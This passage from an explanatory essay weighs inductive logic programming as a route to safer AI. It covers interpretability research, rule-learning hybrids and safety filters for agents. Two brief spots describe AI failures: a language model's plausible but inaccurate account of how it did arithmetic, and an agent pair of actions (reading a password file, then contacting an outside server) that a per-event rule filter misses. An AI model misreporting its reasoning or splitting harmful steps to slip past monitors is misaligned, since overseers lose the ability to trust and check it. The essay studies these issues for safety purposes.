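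Participants also discussed whether symbolic models would stay readable if they grew to cover everything a generally intelligent system knows. Game engines and epidemic simulators are large symbolic models, and engineers can maintain them even though no one person understands every part. But people designed those programs and named their parts. If a system learned billions of nameless parts from data, its readers would have to work out the design and name the parts themselves. Even names that people choose can be unreliable. Wentworth noted that variables in software often stop matching what they supposedly represent, and that many common bugs are of this kind.

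### Where ILP's symbols come from

How much this objection matters for ILP depends on where a predicate comes from. A clerk entered `trained(ann)` in the background knowledge, so an inspector who doubts the label can ask what the clerk checked. If the clerk accepted a certificate of any age, then `trained` means "once passed a course", and the laboratory can tighten the definition or correct the records. Wentworth is right that this information is in the laboratory's procedures and not in the rule, but the internal units of a neural network have no such documentation.

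The learning system creates invented predicates itself, so a reader can't ask anyone what they mean. But their definitions lead back to predicates that people supplied, so a reader who sees that `p1` holds for fathers and mothers can work out that it means "parent". This is harder when invented predicates build on one another, because the reader has to work through several definitions to reach a familiar term. Replacing invented predicates with their definitions would avoid this, but it can make the rules much longer. Without `p1`, great-grandparent needs 2³ = 8 clauses, and the equivalent relation across ten generations would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

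The objection applies in full when a neural network supplies the predicate. Suppose a camera system records `trained(X)` whenever its network detects a training badge. The network might be responding to the colour of the lanyard instead, if trained staff in its data happened to wear blue ones. The learned rule would look the same, and every proof about it would still be valid. To find the mistake, someone would have to work out what the network detects.

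### What researchers can read in a large neural network

Researchers have become much better at understanding neural networks since 2021. One method trains a second network to describe the activity inside a language model as a combination of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. In 2024 researchers at the AI company Anthropic extracted millions of features from one of its models. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers strengthened this feature, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

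In 2025 another Anthropic team traced how features combine to produce an answer. When the model was prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and led to the output "Austin". The researchers then swapped in features for California, and the output changed to "Sacramento". People had chosen the label "Texas" by looking at what activated the features, and the swap tested whether that label was right. Reading a predicate's name in a logic program does not test whether the name is accurate.

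These methods give only a partial view. The team reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and each trace covered a single answer and relied on a simplified substitute for the model. Google DeepMind researchers found in 2025 that features of this kind were worse at detecting harmful requests than a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity. Such a classifier can flag a property researchers already know to look for, but it doesn't explain how the model uses it. Nobody has yet produced an account of a large language model complete enough to show that a dangerous behaviour is absent.

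A language model can also explain its own reasoning, usually in English that is easier to read than a Prolog program. Lipton warned in 2016 that explanations given after the fact can be plausible but misleading, and the Anthropic team documented an example. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the school method of carrying the one. The trace showed that it had instead run two calculations in parallel, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit. In a logic program, the computer runs the same clauses that a person reads.

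## Whether the advantages survive larger problems and hybrid systems

A readable rule is useful only if ILP can learn one that solves the problem. Leech and colleagues doubted that researchers would adopt ILP unless it performed competitively. They conceded that deep learning already led in chemistry and protein-structure prediction, where ILP had once succeeded. According to a summary on Leech's website, ILP "lags far behind NNs on almost all tasks". ILP's safety advantages provide very little protection if people use other systems for their important problems.

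### What limits the search

ILP needs facts such as `trained(ann)`, so someone has to choose the predicates. Many everyday judgements don't reduce to a list of predicates. For example, a supervisor who sends a visitor home for looking unwell would struggle to write down the conditions behind that judgement. Leech and colleagues suspect that most human-level concepts are like this, because they seem to depend on continuous features and on similarity to known examples.

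Even with suitable facts, the number of possible programs grows very quickly as clauses are added. In the island game, there were 32ⁿ possible programs with n clauses. A system that tested them all would need 32 times as much computing for each extra clause, so a computer a million times faster could only handle programs about four clauses longer.

Popper and its successors avoid testing most candidates. Cerna describes several kinds of rule that they can skip. Some have a redundant condition, such as "A is odd and A is an integer", and others have a condition that excludes no negative examples. Many other rules are duplicates with the variables renamed. Recognising every such duplicate is at least as hard as deciding whether two networks of points and lines have the same structure, so Cerna and colleagues use a faster test based on the order of the variables.

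These shortcuts can affect safety. Suppose the laboratory's system considers the rule `permit(X) ← trained(X), supervised(X), adult(X)`. The first two conditions already exclude Bob and Cy, and the third excludes nobody else in the data, so the system can skip the rule. This is fine if the goal is the shortest rule that fits, but a laboratory that wants to keep children out would lose the adult condition unless it added a trained, supervised child to the negative examples.

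The datasets are also small. *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* (2021) judged that existing systems could not work effectively with 10,000 data points. Hillerström and Burghouts (2025), in *Towards Probabilistic Inductive Logic Programming with Neurosymbolic Inference and Relaxation*, say training sets usually contain tens to hundreds of labelled examples, and sometimes thousands. However, *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) credits a family of rule learners called FOLD with accuracy comparable to deep learning. FOLD learns default rules with exceptions from small datasets. This is a strength when the data are already in a neat table, but it does not help with photographs or ordinary text.

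The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1 gives a rough idea of what ILP can currently do. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. In July 2026 Cerna reported that Popper solves 22% of the training puzzles on a single processor core, using general-purpose background knowledge. A preview version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on a separate set of these puzzles in December 2024. The scores aren't directly comparable, because o3 used far more computing and had trained on some of the public puzzles. Still, the gap is large, and language models have improved a great deal since o3's result.

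### Whether more investment would close the gap

Leech and colleagues replied that ILP's record may understate its potential. They counted about 130 listed ILP researchers worldwide, compared with about 420 at one deep learning laboratory and 13,000 people at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

These numbers show that ILP was a small field, but not why. Funders and students favor fields that get results, so low investment may be a consequence of weak performance as well as a cause. Deep learning was also a minority interest until 2012, and the money came after a neural network built by three researchers in Toronto won an image-recognition contest that year by a wide margin.

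More researchers would probably help ILP in some ways, such as by finding better pruning methods. For example, preprocessing by Cropper and Hocquette made learning up to about 33 times faster. In the blind search described above, though, a speedup of that size would only be enough to handle programs one clause longer.

Research that combines neural networks with symbolic methods has grown quickly, so it partly tests whether more effort can remove the main limits of symbolic methods. *A Survey of Neurosymbolic Answer Set Programming* (Rader and Russo, 2025) cites a review that found a large increase in neurosymbolic publications from 2020. The survey covers hybrids that use answer set programming, a relative of Prolog suited to rules with exceptions. These systems often beat purely neural ones on accuracy, but most of the tasks were simple, people had written much of the background knowledge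 by hand, and the systems often ran out of time. The evidence suggests that extra effort has not yet removed the most important limits, the need for symbols and the growth of the search, although six years is a short time and a count of publications is a poor measure of investment.

### What a neural network adds and takes away

A neural network can supply the missing symbols. Richard Evans and Edward Grefenstette of DeepMind built one of the best-known hybrids, differentiable ILP, and described it in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*. Their system generates possible clauses from a template. It gives each clause a weight, whereas a conventional system would either include the clause or leave it out, and it gives each fact a truth value between 0 and 1. It applies the weighted clauses to the facts several times, compares the conclusions with the labels, and adjusts the weights to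 reduce the error. A person can then read the clauses with the largest weights.

This makes the system far more tolerant of clerical mistakes. When the researchers switched 10% of the labels, the average error stayed at 0.000 on four of six tasks. With 20% switched, it ranged from 0.005 to 0.171.

The system also solved all 20 of the small tasks in the main test, including three on which Metagol ran out of time. But success depended on the random starting weights. The system learned a correct rule for multiples of three in only 10% of 200 runs. Evans and Grefenstette argue that a user can run the system many times and keep the result with the lowest training error. The memory limit is harder to work around. It restricts the system to predicates with at most two arguments, so the system could not solve a chess problem that Metagol can.

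For images, the researchers connected the system to a network that already recognised handwritten digits. The combined system learned "less than" from pairs of pictures and still performed well when they withheld 70% of the possible number pairs. Some of the learned programs were easy to read, but others gave the right answers in a roundabout way that would take some time to follow.

A further experiment let the system learn how to turn pictures into symbols while it learned the rule. When the task was to recognise a number's predecessor, it labelled the picture of each digit n as 9 − n, so a picture of 0 became the symbol 9 and a picture of 1 became 8. This reversed the order of the numbers, which let the system use the ready-made "successor" predicate to recognise predecessors. Someone reading the rule would think it recognised successors, and a valid proof about the symbols would give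 a false conclusion about the pictures.

In differentiable ILP, the rules a person reads off may also differ from what the system runs. If several clauses keep substantial weights, the system's answers come from a mixture of them. A proof about the clauses a person reads off applies only if the user discards the weights and runs those clauses alone. Some other hybrids produce no rules to read. According to *Inductive logic programming at 30*, Neural Logic Machines was the only neural approach in 2021 that worked without templates or metarules, and it produced no explicit program.

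Hillerström and Burghouts's system, Propper, keeps the rules separate from the network. It extends Popper to learn from uncertain facts. Suppose an image network gives a probability of 0.33 that one object is a vehicle, 0.68 that another is a bridge, and 0.95 that the first is on the second. Propper multiplies these to get 0.21 for "a vehicle is on a bridge". Ordinary Popper needs yes-or-no facts, so with a cut-off at 0.5 it would discard the vehicle.

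Hillerström and Burghouts tested Propper on everyday photographs by having it learn the pattern "person next to a car" from eight positive and eight negative images. They scored each method by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Propper averaged 0.947, compared with 0.596 for the best version of Popper and 0.668 for a standard statistical classifier. The comparison did not include a large modern vision model. The versions of Popper that Propper builds on are guaranteed to return an optimal program when the facts are perfect, but Propper loses this guarantee when the facts are uncertain.

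Propper's best program had a perfect score, and it described a person as being *on* a car. The system calculated "on" from the positions of boxes drawn around the objects, and in these photographs that measure evidently picked out people standing beside cars. The rule is short and readable, but anyone who took its words literally would misunderstand it.

For a laboratory that let a camera decide who counts as trained, the six properties would fare as follows:

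| Property | What remains when a network supplies `trained(X)` |
|---|---|
| Ease of model specification | The user can restrict the rule, but not what the network counts as training |
| Robustness to input change | Renaming a predicate is still harmless, but a small change to an image may alter a fact |
| Control over inductive bias | The user controls the form of the rule and has much less control over the network |
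| Verification of specifications | Proofs cover the step from facts to decision, and leave out the step from image to facts |
| Post-hoc model editing | An editor can change a clause directly, but correcting the network usually means retraining it |
| Interpretability | The rule is readable, but its predicates may not mean what their names suggest |

According to a prediction on Leech's website, hybrids would lose most of what makes ILP appealing. That seems right for systems that learn symbols and rules together but too pessimistic for systems like Propper, which keep an explicit rule that people can inspect and edit.

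But a correct rule may not be enough. In *Neuro-Symbolic Learning from Temporal Sequences in Safety-Critical Systems*, Lorello, Carnevali and colleagues gave hybrid systems the right safety rules in advance. The systems had to decide whether sequences of images, made from sound recordings, obeyed rules about the order of events. On a rule of the form "whenever p happens, s must eventually follow", the hybrid was right 71% of the time and a purely neural system 59%. On a more complicated rule about responding before a deadline, the hybrid scored 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. Lorello and colleagues blame overfitting in the part that tracks the sequence over time. Reading or proving the rule would not have improved these results, because it was already correct.

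### Using ILP to write rules for another system

Leech and colleagues proposed a different combination, in which ILP produces the specification for another learner. People often can't state a safety rule but can recognise safe and unsafe behaviour, so they would label examples and ILP would turn these into candidate rules. People would then check and edit the rules, prove what they could about them, and pass them to a learner that can handle logical expressions. One candidate is a graph neural network, which operates on objects and the links between them.

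The paper describes this last step as lossless, which is true of copying a formula into another system. But a network trained to obey the formula may still violate it because, as Leech and colleagues acknowledge, training usually only penalises violations. A network that obeyed the laboratory's rule for 99.9% of 10,000 visitors would break it ten times. The transfer is lossless only if something enforces the rule exactly, such as a separate program that checks every decision before the door opens.

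Rens, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Safety Properties from Examples in Relational Domains*, tested the step from examples to rules, without citing the 2021 paper. Their simulated warehouse holds containers of water, containers of rubidium, which explodes on contact with water, and separators. An attempt to move an object succeeds 90% of the time. In the first test, the property to learn was

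P≥0.9 F≤3 [on(X,Y), on(Y,Z), rub(X), sep(Y), wat(Z)].

The property requires a probability of at least 0.9 that, within three steps, a rubidium container sits on a separator that sits on a water container. The researchers generated four or eight safe examples and combined them with zero, four or eight dangerous ones. The system found the property in all six combinations.

Under the second property, a state was safe if two rubidium containers could touch or if two water containers could. The system's language has no "or" operator. Given eight safe examples, the system found no property that fitted when it also had at least four dangerous ones, and returned only uninformative properties when it had none. One run with four safe examples and no dangerous ones returned the property that some object will probably end up on top of another, which is useless as a safety rule. Finding no property is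 better than returning a useless one, because the user can see that something is wrong.

Even the successful test shows how hard it is to choose the language. The language it used also has no "not", so it can't directly express the prohibition "never put rubidium on water". Under the property above, a warehouse with no rubidium would count as dangerous, because it could never contain the required stack. The property also holds whenever *some* way of acting would reach the safe arrangement, even if the system in charge would not act that way. Rens and colleagues describe a version for a known way of acting but did not test it. They also did not train another learner to obey the results or ask experts to label the examples.

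A more recent system, *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the whole proposal. It uses ILP to revise safety rules for AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools or robots. It starts with rules written by experts and records of agents' actions that people have labelled safe or unsafe. AutoSpec finds the records that the rules misclassify and uses ILP to search for predicates that separate the missed dangers from the false alarms. It then tests edits based on those predicates and keeps the best one. For instance, it can add an exception to a rule against destructive commands so that agents may delete temporary files.

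ILP's guidance matters because a rule can require, forbid or ignore each of 24 predicates, which gives 3²⁴, or about 282 billion, possible combinations. Within five rounds of editing on 291 records, AutoSpec raised F1 to 0.98 for agents that run code and 0.93 for agents that control robots. Ma and colleagues report that ILP guidance improved F1 by up to 4.8 times over a simpler search.

AutoSpec avoids the problem with lossless transfer because its rules run directly as a filter on the agent's actions. But people still write the 16 to 24 predicates for each domain, and a danger that none of them describes will get through. Ma and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a password file and then contacts an outside server. Each action may be harmless alone, and a rule examines only one event at a time, so catching the pair would require a predicate that looks back at earlier actions.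 AutoSpec's scoring also favours a balance between missed dangers and false alarms, whereas a laboratory handling explosives would accept many false alarms to avoid one miss.

### When a language model writes the program

ILP is no longer the only practical way to learn programs that a computer can check. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses a neural network to write mathematical proofs in a formal language called Lean, and a separate program checks every step. AlphaEvolve, which the company announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to computer programs, then runs each version to score it. It produced a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method.

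A language model could likewise read the laboratory's four examples, propose a definition of `permit`, and pass it to the resolution procedure described earlier. The inspector would not need to trust or understand the model, because the proof would depend only on the clauses. Verification, editing and readable output would then be much less distinctive advantages of ILP, since they come from the program, however it was found.

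ILP keeps an advantage in the search. If Popper runs out of candidates, the user knows that no program within the chosen limits fits the examples, whereas a language model that fails may have missed one. Both approaches depend on people specifying the right goal. Lean can check that a proof establishes a theorem, but not that the theorem is the one people needed, and a program can score well on a badly chosen test.

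The 2021 paper seems to have drawn no detailed published reply. In the wider debate, sceptics object that nobody has yet shown a neurosymbolic design to be meaningfully safer than deep learning. Adoption is also an obstacle, because a new company with a safer method would have to overtake the leading laboratories, which have already invested heavily in neural networks, or persuade them to use it.

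Schoots and Skalse, who co-wrote the paper, have since worked on other approaches. Schoots has studied how to remove particular abilities from language models by deleting some of their neurons. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Skalse co-wrote with David Dalrymple and others, proposes that an AI system should come with a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. Like the 2021 proposal, it separates the safety rule from the system that must obey it, but it does not depend on ILP to supply the rule.
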